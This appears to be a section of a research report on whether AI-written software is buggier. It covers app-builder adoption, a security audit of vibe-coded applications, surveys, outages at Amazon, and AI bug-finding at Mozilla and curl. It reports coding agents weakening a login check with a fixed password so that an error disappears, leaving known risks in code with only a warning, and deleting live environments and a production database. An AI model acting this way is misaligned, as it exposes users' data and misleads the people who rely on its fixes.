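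Lovable, one of the app builders that da Mota compared, launched in November 2024. By August 2026 people had created more than 60 million projects with it, according to Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026). In November users were starting 1.2 million new projects a week, according to *How did Lovable grow so fast?* by Verna (2026), the company's head of growth. That is about 70% more than the rate Lovable reported early in the year, which was just over 100,000 new applications a day.

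Most of these users seem to be new to programming. Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026) reports that 80% of the people building on the service describe their role as non-technical. Business Insider's *5 Surprising Things We Just Learned About the People Who Use Lovable* (2026) reports that more than 14,300 users answered the company's survey, many of them consultants, marketers, designers and salespeople. About 80% of users build alone, so they probably have no colleague to review the code. Stan's *Lovable* (2026) points out that the company collected these figures itself and that nobody has audited them. Some marketers can program, and people who answer a company's survey may not be typical users, so the share of newcomers could be well below 80%.

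Another service, Emergent, has 6 million users, according to TrendWatching's *Mass Builders* (2026). People use it to build business applications in plain language. In a May 2026 survey for Zapier, which sells automation tools to people who don't program, about a third of those shipping software had no technical background. They may write much less than a third of the code. In the earlier example with professionals and newcomers, the average bug rate rose once newcomers wrote more than about 16% of the code, but no published figure gives the actual share written by people without a technical background.

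Most projects probably never reach the public. In the audit described below, 11% of the applications researchers collected were live on the internet. If the same share held for Lovable, its users would put about 130,000 new applications online each week. This is a rough guess, because the researchers left out very small and undocumented projects.

The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that developers released about 600,000 new apps in Apple's App Store in 2025, up 30% on the year before, and about 560,000 in the first half of 2026 (Sellers, 2026, *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*). The yearly number had earlier fallen to a low of about 420,000 (TechSpot, *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps*). These estimates don't separate newcomers from professionals, who also release more apps when agents write the code.

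### An audit of 200 live applications

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, began with 74,800 GitHub projects that contained traces of Claude Code or Lovable. They removed tutorials, projects with fewer than 500 lines of code or ten commits, and others that nobody was likely to use. They then kept only projects in which an AI had made the first commit and written at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. This left 9,041 applications, including 8,695 web applications. Of these, 984 were live, and they chose 200 at random.

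The researchers had two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, audit each application twice, with different security instructions each time. The agents produced 11,150 reports of possible vulnerabilities. After the researchers merged duplicates and kept only flaws that an AI had introduced, 2,125 remained. Another agent then traced how an attacker could reach each flaw and sent harmless test requests to the live site, which cut the number to 1,287. Two researchers checked these by hand and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable.

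This procedure is far more reliable than counting scanner warnings. The agents also seem to have missed few vulnerabilities. Two outside security researchers audited 20 of the applications without seeing the earlier results and found none that the agents had overlooked.

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, and the average was 5.9. The researchers rated 18.5% of the vulnerabilities critical and 47.3% high. The most common type was broken access control, which lets people see or change things they shouldn't. It affected 64% of the applications. One platform for healthcare providers exposed a large amount of customer information.

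| Size of application | Applications | Vulnerabilities per application | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 lines | 15 | 2.13 | 0.85 |
| 5,000 to 8,000 lines | 78 | 4.31 | 0.67 |
| 8,000 to 20,000 lines | 83 | 6.28 | 0.53 |
| More than 20,000 lines | 24 | 12.38 | 0.22 |

The largest applications had almost six times as many vulnerabilities as the smallest but only about a quarter as many per line. The number per application matters more than the number per line to people whose data an application stores.

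Deng and colleagues did not audit any human-written applications, so their study can't show whether people would have done better. They list figures "for reference only" from OWASP, a foundation that ranks the most serious web security risks. OWASP found broken access control in 3.74% of applications, compared with 64% in the audit, but it used different methods on a much wider range of software. Four AI audits of the source code, followed by checks on the live site, will probably find more flaws than routine testing does, just as more careful audits found errors in more spreadsheets. Researchers could make a fair comparison by running the same audit on small web applications that people wrote before code-generation models existed.

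The makers may not have been newcomers either. Many professionals use Claude Code, and someone who publishes code on GitHub with a written description probably knows more about software than the average Lovable user. Deng and colleagues analysed the Claude Code and Lovable projects separately and found that vulnerabilities were about equally widespread in both groups and had similar causes. If Lovable's users know much less about programming, this suggests that a maker's skill does little to improve security when an AI writes nearly all the code and nobody reads it. But the researchers had no information about the makers' skills, so this is a guess.

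The audit also covered only vulnerabilities, so a booking application that gives two customers the same appointment would have passed if it kept their data safe.

### Why the vulnerabilities were there

Deng and colleagues read the faulty code, its history and the comments around it to work out how each vulnerability arose. They identified eight causes and grouped them into three classes. In a memory defect, the agent did not carry a security requirement through the whole project. In an objective defect, it put a working feature ahead of security. In a knowledge defect, the agent or the user did not recognise what security required.

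| Class | What went wrong | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | The agent protected one part of the application but not others | 110 | 9.3% |
| Memory | Temporary code stayed in the finished application | 50 | 4.2% |
| Objective | The agent chose a design fit only for a demonstration | 174 | 14.7% |
| Objective | The agent fixed an error by weakening a protection | 100 | 8.4% |
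| Knowledge | The request didn't mention a necessary protection, and the agent left it out | 658 | 55.5% |
| Knowledge | The application relied on a safety step that the user didn't take | 72 | 6.1% |
| Knowledge | The agent relied on a technical feature that didn't exist | 13 | 1.1% |
| Knowledge | The instructions themselves were insecure | 9 | 0.8% |

In one application, the agent left a note in the login code to add a password check later. Nobody added the check, and the live version signed users in without checking their passwords. In another, the agent got around a login error by adding a second way to log in, with a fixed password. This looks like a successful repair to a newcomer, because she reported a broken login and now it works.

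Some vulnerabilities depended on what the user did next. One application saved backup copies of its database in the project folder, and the agent relied on the user to keep them out of the public code. The user published them on GitHub, exposing people's names, email addresses and scrambled passwords. An experienced programmer would probably have known to exclude those files.

The largest group, 658 vulnerabilities, came from breaking rules that a specialist takes for granted, such as checking permissions on the server and not only in the browser. Similarly, agents in Wu and colleagues' tests did worst when the request didn't say which data to protect. But Deng and colleagues could see the code but not the conversations that produced it, so they could attribute a vulnerability to an insecure instruction only if the instruction survived in the project's files. Users' unsafe requests may therefore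 have caused more than the nine vulnerabilities attributed to them.

### The missing rules behind CVE-2025-48757

One well-known case is CVE-2025-48757, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities that concerns the databases behind sites people built with Lovable. Its severity score is 9.3 out of 10.

On a conventional website, code on the company's server checks what a visitor may see before it sends any data to the visitor's browser. Many sites made with AI app builders have little such code, and the browser queries an online database directly. The database therefore needs its own rules, called row-level security, about who may read or change each row of a table. In a hairdresser's table of bookings, for example, a rule might let signed-in customers read only the rows that contain their own account number.

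On the affected sites these rules were insufficient, so people who had not signed in could get other users' data. The makers would have had trouble noticing the flaw. The hairdresser's booking page requests only the current customer's appointments from the database, so it looks the same with or without the rule. She could sign in with two test accounts, see the right bookings in each, and conclude that the site was safe. To find the flaw, she would have to test what the database returns to requests her page never makes, which she is unlikely to think of unless she already knows about the rule.

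The catalogue lists this problem once, however many sites it affected, so a count of published vulnerabilities does not show its scale. The flaw is also harder to fix than the one in Seattle Cloud's apps, which the company could correct in its shared template. Each Lovable site has its own tables, and the right access rule depends on what they contain. For example, anyone may read a hairdresser's price list, but not her bookings.

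App-building platforms can easily detect a table that has no rules automatically, although they can't always tell whether an existing rule matches what the owner wants. Lovable says it has added automatic and scheduled security scanning since December 2025, but it did not say in its announcement how many vulnerabilities the scans catch.

### Which prompts and set-ups helped

Deng and colleagues also tested whether different instructions or models would have prevented the vulnerabilities. They chose 70 of them, restored each project to its state just before the vulnerability appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again. They ran each of eight set-ups three times per vulnerability, 1,680 runs in total, and checked by hand whether the same or a similar vulnerability came back. The basic set-up used GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, with a short request of the kind a non-expert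 might write, and each of the others changed one thing.

| Set-up | Runs in which the vulnerability came back |
|---|---|
| Basic set-up | 25.7% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6-Luna) | 39.5% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 26.2% |
| Request for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Request that the agent review its changes | 23.8% |
| Added security instructions for the agent | 11.9% |
| Request for code that is ready for production | 11.0% |
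| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |

Asking for code that was "ready for production" more than halved the rate and worked about as well as a special set of security instructions. An app builder could add this wording to every request, as it could the one-sentence security reminder in Wu and colleagues' tests. Asking the agent to review its own changes made little difference.

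The detailed technical request did worst. Deng and colleagues think the agent followed the instructions more literally and used less of its own judgement. They had deliberately left the security requirement out of every request, so a professional who mentioned it would probably get a better result, while a newcomer who pastes in technical instructions she doesn't understand could get a worse result.

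In 90 of the 434 runs in which a vulnerability came back, the agent wrote that the code was risky but left it in, often with only a warning or a comment. Such warnings do little for someone who can't judge them. Deng and colleagues suggest that tools should block unresolved risks instead.

The 25.7% in the basic set-up doesn't mean that newer models would avoid three-quarters of such vulnerabilities. The researchers picked cases in which something had already gone wrong, and agents vary from run to run. In 22% of cases, three identical runs gave different results. Even the original agents might not have repeated all their mistakes. The researchers also checked only for the original vulnerability, so the new code could contain others.

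### A treatment calculator and a school-trip application

Two reports by makers describe ordinary bugs as well as security, though each covers only the makers' own projects. In *Vibe coding for clinicians* (Ong, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026), a group of mostly British eye specialists describe small tools they built. One calculates the time since a patient's last eye injection, which doctors otherwise work out by counting weeks on a calendar. It took less than 15 minutes to build and saves about 30 seconds per patient, so after about 30 patients it had saved as much time as it took to build. The maker checked the code and the results before using it. A doctor can test such a tool well without reading code, by counting the weeks herself and comparing.

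Another tool, Cataract Calendar, began as a Lovable prototype. It prints a schedule of eye drops for patients recovering from surgery, who take only about half their doses on average. A bug could give many patients the wrong schedule, and they would have no easy way to notice. The makers plan quality checks and a hospital review before testing it with patients.

Ong and colleagues propose matching the checks to the risk. For a personal tool that uses no patient data, the maker's own testing is enough. If a department relies on the tool, a second person should review its logic and someone should be responsible for maintaining it. Tools that patients use, or that affect treatment, need formal validation and preferably a professional developer. This is sensible, but relies on makers to notice when a personal tool has become a shared one. The clinicians had varying amounts of programming experience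 and didn't count the bugs in their tools, so we can't calculate a bug rate from their report.

Mancas and Mancas tested their application much more thoroughly in *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026). Cristina Mancas, who teaches primary education and has no background in software development, wrote a detailed description of an application for managing school trips. Her co-author, a database specialist, added four technical sentences. Google AI Studio built the application in about seven minutes, and the two then spent more than 24 hours testing it.

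Much of it worked. The application refused to store two schools with the same name in one town, and it offered a class trip only to pupils in that class. But testing found many faults:

- The calendar control blocked birth dates before 2013, but users could type in any date, even one in the future.
- A pupil's age did not change after a user corrected the birth date.
- In a table of trip totals, the headings were one column out of line with the numbers.
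- The list of pupils who had not paid included everyone who had signed up.
- The application accepted a trip in the year 1.

The description did not cover impossible trip dates, the kind of gap a programmer would usually fill. The other four faults affected things that the description did cover or that any user would expect to work.

Most of these faults were visible on the screen, and the teacher tested how the application behaved. A newcomer who knows her subject can therefore find many ordinary bugs if she spends long enough looking. But few people will spend a day testing something that took seven minutes to make. The database specialist built a version in about four hours, but the paper doesn't report a similar test of it, so the two can't be compared for bugs.

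*Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) suggests that makers often test very little. It reviewed 101 blog posts, articles and other accounts of vibe coding and found many people who skipped testing, accepted the code unchanged or asked the AI to check its own work. Some had built a product that they couldn't repair when it broke. The review can't show how common this is, because it looked for people who used AI code with little checking and left out accounts by experienced developers who had checked it carefully.

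### What the applications replace

Whether newcomers' software exposes people to more bugs depends on what they would have used without it. Sometimes they would have used professional software. Lovable reports that Nursa, an American company, is retiring ten commercial software services as its teams build their own tools. Professional products have usually had years of bug reports from many customers, so a replacement made by one employee may well have more bugs, at least at first. But it may also do less, which leaves fewer places for bugs.

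In other cases the alternative is a spreadsheet. Careful auditors found errors in 94% of the spreadsheets they checked, and Deng and colleagues found vulnerabilities in 91% of the applications they audited, but these figures are hard to compare because the audits counted different faults. A better comparison would look at the mistakes people make when they do the same job with each tool. An application can prevent some mistakes, for instance by not letting a user enrol a pupil in two classes in the same year.

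Moving a spreadsheet online also creates a security risk. If a club secretary keeps members' addresses in a file on her laptop, a wrong formula can't show them to strangers. If she replaces the file with a web application, she may make fewer mistakes in the membership fees but expose every address. A study that counted only ordinary errors or only vulnerabilities could therefore be misleading.

Without these applications, their users would often have no software for the task. Commercial developers had little reason to make the eye specialists' injection calculator. As with the sports club's payments program, the doctor is better off using the calculator if it makes fewer mistakes than she would by hand. Ong and colleagues say hand counting is prone to error but don't measure how often errors occur.

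No survey appears to have asked makers what their applications replaced. Lovable says people build websites, online shops, customer databases, and inventory and personnel systems. Many of these would otherwise be commercial products or spreadsheets. Several store other people's data, so their vulnerabilities matter more than those of a private calculator.

### How many people use them

In August, Lovable's applications were getting over 900 million visits a month, or about 15 for each of its 60 million projects. The typical project probably gets far fewer, because a handful of popular ones raise the average and most may never go online. Business Insider reports that 60.5% of the users in Lovable's survey were not yet earning anything from their projects, although most hoped to.

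App stores show a similar pattern. *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026) reports that the number of new apps in Apple's store doubled in the first half of 2026, while downloads rose by only 2%. According to *AI正在制造App过剩时代* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese article on the study by Demirer and colleagues, the study counted new apps as failing to find an audience if they had fewer than 10 ratings or fewer than 100 downloads in their first three months.

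Ratings and reviews provide little evidence about newcomers' apps so far. Obelisk Club's *App Store 2026 in numbers* (2026) examined 178,637 apps that had appeared in Apple's charts since October. Bugs and broken features made up 10.9% of the complaints in one- and two-star reviews, a slightly smaller share than subscriptions and prices. The figures don't distinguish apps by who built them, and they exclude apps that never reached a chart. A study of newcomers' apps would also need ratings for unpopular apps, many of which have too few to analyse.

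Newcomers may be more likely to abandon their applications, but professionals do it too. Obelisk Club found that 20.3% of the apps in the charts had gone at least a year without an update, and 9.8% more than three years, which means those older apps date from before vibe coding. Evidence on newcomers' products is anecdotal. Brodzinski (2026), in *You (Still) Can't Vibe-Code a Product*, followed up three Lovable-built products with notable early revenue and found that the owners of one had since quietly sold it.

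Use inside companies is harder to see. Constantin (2026), in *'Now you can have an agent navigate it'*, reports that two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies use Lovable, often after employees found it themselves. When employees adopt a tool without telling the IT department, the applications they build with it may have no bug tickets and nobody to maintain them after the maker leaves. Lovable now offers companies a way to clean up abandoned applications.

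Low use reduces the harm from ordinary bugs more than the harm from vulnerabilities. An abandoned booking application that nobody opens won't give anyone a wrong appointment. But if it is still online, its database may still hold every past customer's phone number, and a single attacker who finds it could steal them all.

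## Surveys and outage reports

Surveys of programmers and outage reports can show that a kind of failure happens, but they rarely include the number of bugs or the amount of code, so they provide little evidence about the rate of bugs. They also mostly concern professionals. Journalists nevertheless often quote them as evidence that AI has made software buggier.

### DORA's survey

In June and July 2025, DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, surveyed nearly 5,000 people who build and run software. According to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), 90% used AI at work, but 61% never let it work in the background as an agent. The answers therefore mostly concern autocomplete and chat.

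DORA measured what it calls instability with two questions. One asked for the approximate percentage of releases that made the service worse and needed a repair. The other asked what percentage of deployments (releases of code to the live system) in the last six months were unplanned and fixed a bug that users could see. The second question comes close to measuring escaped bugs per release, though respondents estimated their answers. About 13% of respondents put the share at 4% or less, and 47% put it above 16%.

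The share also depends on how a team groups its fixes into deployments. Suppose a team deploys 20 times a month, and two of those deployments fix three bugs each. Its share is 10%. If it deploys each fix separately, it makes 24 deployments, six of which fix bugs, and the share rises to 25% even though the number of bugs is the same.

DORA measured AI adoption by combining how much people relied on AI, how often they turned to it, and how much they trusted its output. Among people in similar jobs and workplaces, those with higher adoption reported more instability, but also faster delivery and better code. All ten estimates in DORA's chart are small, at most about 0.2 standard deviations. At 0.2, someone whose adoption is one standard deviation above average would report more instability than an average adopter about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no relationship.

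A survey taken at one moment can't show what caused the difference, since pressure to release quickly could lead to both AI use and instability. DORA says in a note that it now describes comparisons between people, not effects, although its summary still states that AI "increases delivery instability". Dislike of AI is unlikely to explain the finding, since trust in AI raises the adoption score. DORA is also part of Google, which sells AI tools, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

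The results on code quality deserve less weight. Of the respondents, 59% said AI had improved the quality of their code and 10% said it had made it worse. The question, which DORA's *Survey Questions* reproduces, doesn't mention bugs or define quality. People who trust AI's output probably also think well of code they wrote with it, and the experiments with programmers found that such confidence can be misplaced.

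In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 7.2% more instability and 1.5% less throughput (a measure of how quickly and how often teams deliver changes). In 2025, heavier AI users had higher throughput, but the analyst firm RedMonk (2025) points out that the link with instability remained. DORA's 2024 and 2025 reports use different units, so they can't show whether that link grew or shrank. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that he was not surprised to see speed improve before stability, because teams are always under pressure to move faster. DORA also checked whether faster delivery made up for the instability and found no sign that it did.

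DORA doesn't appear to have published a 2026 edition of its annual survey. In May it released a report on AI's return on investment, which DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) discusses. A blog post, *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), attributes two figures to the report: a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents and a rise of 242% in incidents per pull request. Faros had already published almost the same numbers, 58% and 243%, so the figures probably come from Faros's data and shouldn't be counted as a second finding. The post also mentions a model in which the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. If the company also made 30% more changes, it would have 56% more failures, but the 6% is a modeled rate, not a measured one.

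### Why four in five companies report an incident

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, October 2026) reports a survey by Undo, which sells debugging tools. In July and August, Undo questioned 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies that develop complex, mission-critical software. Of these leaders, 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months.

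This figure can't be turned into a bug rate, because a company counts whether it had one incident or many. The chance of at least one incident grows with the number of changes. A company that makes 200 changes in six months has an 81% chance of an incident if 1 change in 120 causes one. A company that makes 2,000 changes has the same chance if 1 in 1,200 does. If every company made twice as many changes of the same quality, the share with an incident would rise from 81% to 96%.

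Stokel-Walker gives no matching figure for incidents linked to code that people wrote, which might also be above 80% at large companies with complicated software. The leaders also had to decide for themselves what counted as "linked". Because AI now helps with much of the code at such companies, many of the changes that fail will have involved it.

Several other companies published similar surveys in 2026. Qodo, which sells code review, reported its survey in *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident*. IT Brief UK covered a survey by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, and Digital IT News covered one by CloudBees, which sells software delivery tools, in *State of Code Abundance 2026 Released by CloudBees*. Lightrun, which sells tools for debugging live systems, polled people who keep such systems running (Knowles, 2026, *AI code still needs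 production debugging, report finds*).

| Sponsor | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Undo | 300 engineering leaders | 81% had an incident or outage linked to AI tools in six months |
| Qodo | 500 American engineers and leaders | 89% had at least one AI-related incident, and one in four a complete outage |
| New Relic | Technology leaders | 82% had a failure linked to AI code in six months |
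| CloudBees | More than 200 technology leaders | 81% had failures tied to AI code |
| Lightrun | 200 leaders of operations teams | 43% of AI code needs manual debugging after release |

The first four results agree closely, but they share the same weaknesses, so their agreement adds little evidence. All five sponsors sell products that worried managers might buy.

Companies also sometimes misstate survey results or their sources when they repeat them. New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026) has the heading "78% more incidents", but the sentence below it gives 78% as the share of people who report more incidents. Dynatrace, another monitoring company, attributes the 43% figure to a VentureBeat survey, although VentureBeat seems only to have featured Lightrun's. Lightrun's *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026) cites DORA's 2025 research for the claim that code instability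 is "up almost 10%". DORA compared people at one moment and gave its estimate in standard deviations, so that estimate can't support a 10% rise over time.

Survey answers about AI can swing widely from year to year. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that Atlassian, which makes Jira, found the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The tools improved a great deal that year, so the fall probably reflects a change in expectations or in who answered. Atlassian also found that engineering leaders report spending more time than developers do on managing and correcting AI output. Most of the surveys in the table asked leaders, so developers might have given different answers.

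Programmers' skill affects which problems they notice. In a July 2025 survey by Fastly, a cloud services company, nearly 30% of senior engineers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17% of juniors. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports these figures and adds that seniors ship about two and a half times as much AI code as juniors. Juniors may have less to fix, or they may miss more. This uncertainty would be much greater in a survey of newcomers.

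### Who reads the code

Surveys about checking are more useful, because people know whether they read the code. In New Relic's survey, nearly 62% of leaders said their teams often trust AI code enough to release it without checking it line by line. Leaders surveyed by Undo estimated that 35% of AI code goes live before their engineers fully understand it. In November, Cawley (2026) reported in *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* on a study that found verification "has not kept pace". Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* describes the same bottleneck. Sonar makes the code-checking tool SonarQube and recruited some of its 1,100 respondents from its own users, who probably care more than most about checking code.

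*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) gives a more reassuring picture. It observed 13 experienced developers for 45 minutes each as they worked with coding agents between August and October 2025. Nine, all working within their own area of expertise, reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, working on unfamiliar tasks, set the requirements and watched what the program did, but did not necessarily read the code. The last wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the project.

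This suggests that how carefully people review code depends on their knowledge of the subject as well as on whether they are professionals. Outside their own field, these developers worked somewhat more like newcomers, though they still rejected components that the agent tried to install and used a debugger when the program malfunctioned. The samples are tiny, and people may check more carefully when a researcher is watching.

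Huang and colleagues also surveyed 99 experienced developers, who said they had to modify the agent's code about half the time. The team emailed 4,141 people active in AI-related projects on GitHub, and only 6% responded, so the sample leans towards enthusiasts. Developers may also have become less careful about reviewing AI code since 2025. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people now rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether".

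Most of the evidence on vibe coders comes from what people write about their own work. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 266 sources, 190 of them blogs, reports, videos and other material from outside academic journals. It describes people accepting code because of how it behaves, without reading all of it, and warns that over a long session their trust can grow beyond what the evidence supports. Fawzy and colleagues found the same uncritical habits in a smaller review.

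Neither review can show how common these habits are, because people are more likely to write about dramatic successes and disasters. Siddeeq and colleagues rated the evidence on short-term quality and defects as weak. Only 58 of the 146 sources that dealt directly with vibe coding were empirical studies or tests of tools.

### Amazon's outages

The best-known failures blamed on AI code happened at Amazon. In March 2026 its retail business called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages on its website and app. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) quotes a report by the Financial Times, which saw the briefing note. The note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

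According to Nolan, CNBC reported that somebody deleted the reference to AI from the document before the meeting. Amazon replied that the meeting was a regular weekly one, that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause was not AI. It said its systems had allowed an engineering team's error to have a broader impact than it should have.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If an engineer approves a faulty AI-assisted change too readily and no safeguard limits the damage, the note can name AI as a factor while the company calls the event a user error. The deletion could be a correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment. Amazon has an interest in playing down AI's role because it sells AI coding tools, but the staff who wrote the note may have been guessing before the investigation was finished.

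The same difficulty arises with an earlier failure at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business. In December 2025 a tool that customers use to work out their costs was interrupted for 13 hours. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon called this a user error too. Orosz agrees that the engineer is responsible for setting limits on an agent, but adds that agents can cause damage in ways developers don't expect.

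Whoever was to blame, the effect on the bug rate depends on whether the failure would have happened if people had done the work by hand, and nobody outside Amazon can tell. Kiro's deletion was also a harmful action on a live system rather than a fault in a program, so it would appear in a count of outages but not in a study of code.

Software engineer Alexey Grigorev published an account of a similar accident, which happened while he was using Claude Code to update a website. Because of a set-up mistake on his new laptop, the automation could not tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. The agent destroyed the live system, including a database with years of course records. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and that letting it make the changes itself had removed checks that should have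 stopped the deletion. His account of the cause is unusually reliable because he had nothing to gain by blaming himself.

Ordinary bugs rarely get as much attention as outages. Orosz noticed that Claude's website erased the first words he typed when the page finished loading. The bug affected every paying customer, and Anthropic fixed it within three days of his public complaint. Anthropic generates about 80% of its code with Claude Code, so Orosz assumes that AI wrote much of the site, but he doesn't know whether it wrote the faulty part. The bug never stopped the service, so it would not appear in outage records.

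### Counting outages over time

A long series of outage counts might show a change after 2021, but no published series appears to separate outages caused by bugs from other outages. Stack Overflow writes in *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?* that 2025 had a higher level of outages and other incidents, but it gives no count and concedes that it can't tie them all to AI. CodeRabbit sponsored the post, which ends with an offer of a free trial of the company's review tool.

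The closest thing to a time series is data on builds. CircleCI, which sells a service that builds and tests code automatically, analysed 22 million runs from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports that the success rate on main branches, the shared versions of projects, had recovered from a five-year low. This is a good sign, since teams were also running more checks per run, which would normally make failures more common. But, as in the trials at Microsoft and Accenture, build results miss the bugs that reach users.

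Even good data on outages over time would be hard to interpret, because the amount of software keeps changing. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify reviewed its quality and reliability controls as the number of changes grew. Dynatrace quotes GitHub's chief operating officer as saying that GitHub recorded 1 billion commits in 2025 and now records about 275 million a week, a pace of about 14 billion a year. Outage counts also rise when a service gains customers, companies monitor their systems better, or more websites depend on the same cloud provider, so that one broken machine interrupts them all.

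Suppose a country has 100 large outages a year, 40 from faulty software changes and 60 from hardware, traffic and other causes. If companies release 30% more changes and the risk per change stays the same, the total rises to 112. A count of 100 can vary by about 10 from year to year by chance, so one year's figures could not reliably show the increase. If AI also made each change 20% less likely to cause an outage, the total would be about 102, too close to 100 to show that changes had become safer.

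Reports of outages also leave out those that AI prevented. If an agent writes a test that stops a faulty payment system from going live, there is no incident to investigate or report. A list of AI-related outages that omits these near misses can only grow, even if the tools prevent more outages than they cause.

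## AI that finds and fixes bugs

AI models add bugs when they write code, but they can also find and fix bugs, including ones that people wrote decades ago. The total number of bugs in software depends on both effects.

### Stock and flow

The number of bugs in a program grows only when new code adds more bugs than fixes remove. A team can therefore write buggier code than before and still end the year with fewer bugs in its program, if it fixes enough old ones.

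Suppose a program gains 200 escaped bugs a year, and its developers find and fix 20% of the existing ones each year. The number of bugs settles at 1,000, where the 200 fixed each year match the 200 added. In general, it settles at the number added each year divided by the share fixed each year. If AI doubles the additions to 400 a year, the total climbs towards 2,000. If AI also helps the developers fix 50% of the bugs each year, the total settles at 800 instead, which is lower than before AI.

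The table shows what happens if additions stay at 200 and only the searching improves, from 20% to 50%.

| | Bugs at start of year | Added | Found and fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Year 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 500 |
| Year 2 | 700 | 200 | 350 |
| Year 3 | 550 | 200 | 275 |
| Long run | 400 | 200 | 200 |

The developers fix two and a half times as many bugs in the first year. The number then gradually falls back to its original level, though the program improves throughout. If they instead added twice as many bugs and searched as before, fixes would rise slowly, from 200 a year to 240 and then 272. A sudden jump in bugs found is therefore more likely to come from better searching than from worse code.

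### Old bugs in widely used programs

Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for vulnerabilities, found a memory error in the database program SQLite in 2024, before the faulty code reached an official release. In August 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched open-source programs for vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, and they also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted.

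Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model at first available only to selected organisations, to look for security bugs in its Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the model found 271, which Mozilla fixed in a single release. Mozilla rated 11 of them low, 80 moderate and 180 high, a rating for bugs that normal use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger. One of the bugs AI found was 15 years old and another was 20. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 Firefox security bugs a month through 2025 and 423 in April 2026, of which AI found roughly 345.

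Mozilla had tried older models such as GPT-4, but they raised too many false alarms to be practical. The newer system can write and run a test that triggers a suspected bug, so it can discard bugs it can't reproduce. A high severity rating doesn't mean an attacker could take over the browser with that bug alone, since that usually requires chaining several bugs. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* reports Mozilla's view that an elite human researcher could also have found all 271. If so, the main change is that searching for bugs takes much less work.

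Results from curl, a data-transfer program with an estimated 30 billion installations, are more mixed. Stenberg (2026), who leads the project, writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in eight to ten months. A Mythos scan of curl in May listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which curl's security team accepted one. It also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with few false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing, but that AI tools in general find far more problems than traditional code analysers.

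In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 more claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg sorts them by how the maintainers judged them in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a suggested fix that would have created a vulnerability | 1 |

The false-alarm rate is 9% if any real bug counts as a success and 89% if only vulnerabilities do. Curl had recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability, which partly explains the 89%. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* gives a confirmation rate of 15% to 16% for the reports curl received earlier in the year.

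Stenberg adds that AI tends to find problems no user ever ran into. Fixing 41 of them leaves 41 fewer bugs in the code but barely changes what users experience. Fixing them matters more for security, because attackers deliberately create conditions that ordinary users don't. Some of the bugs AI finds are also serious. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced an early release in October to fix a high-severity flaw, curl's first since 2023. He writes that every recent report has involved AI to some extent, so AI probably helped to find this one.

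### The work of checking reports

People still have to check that each reported fault is real, write or review the fix, and warn users. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. By late May, curl was receiving over one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg was spending nearly all his working time on them. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July so they could rest and work on other things. Since late October, they have asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public so that more volunteers can help.

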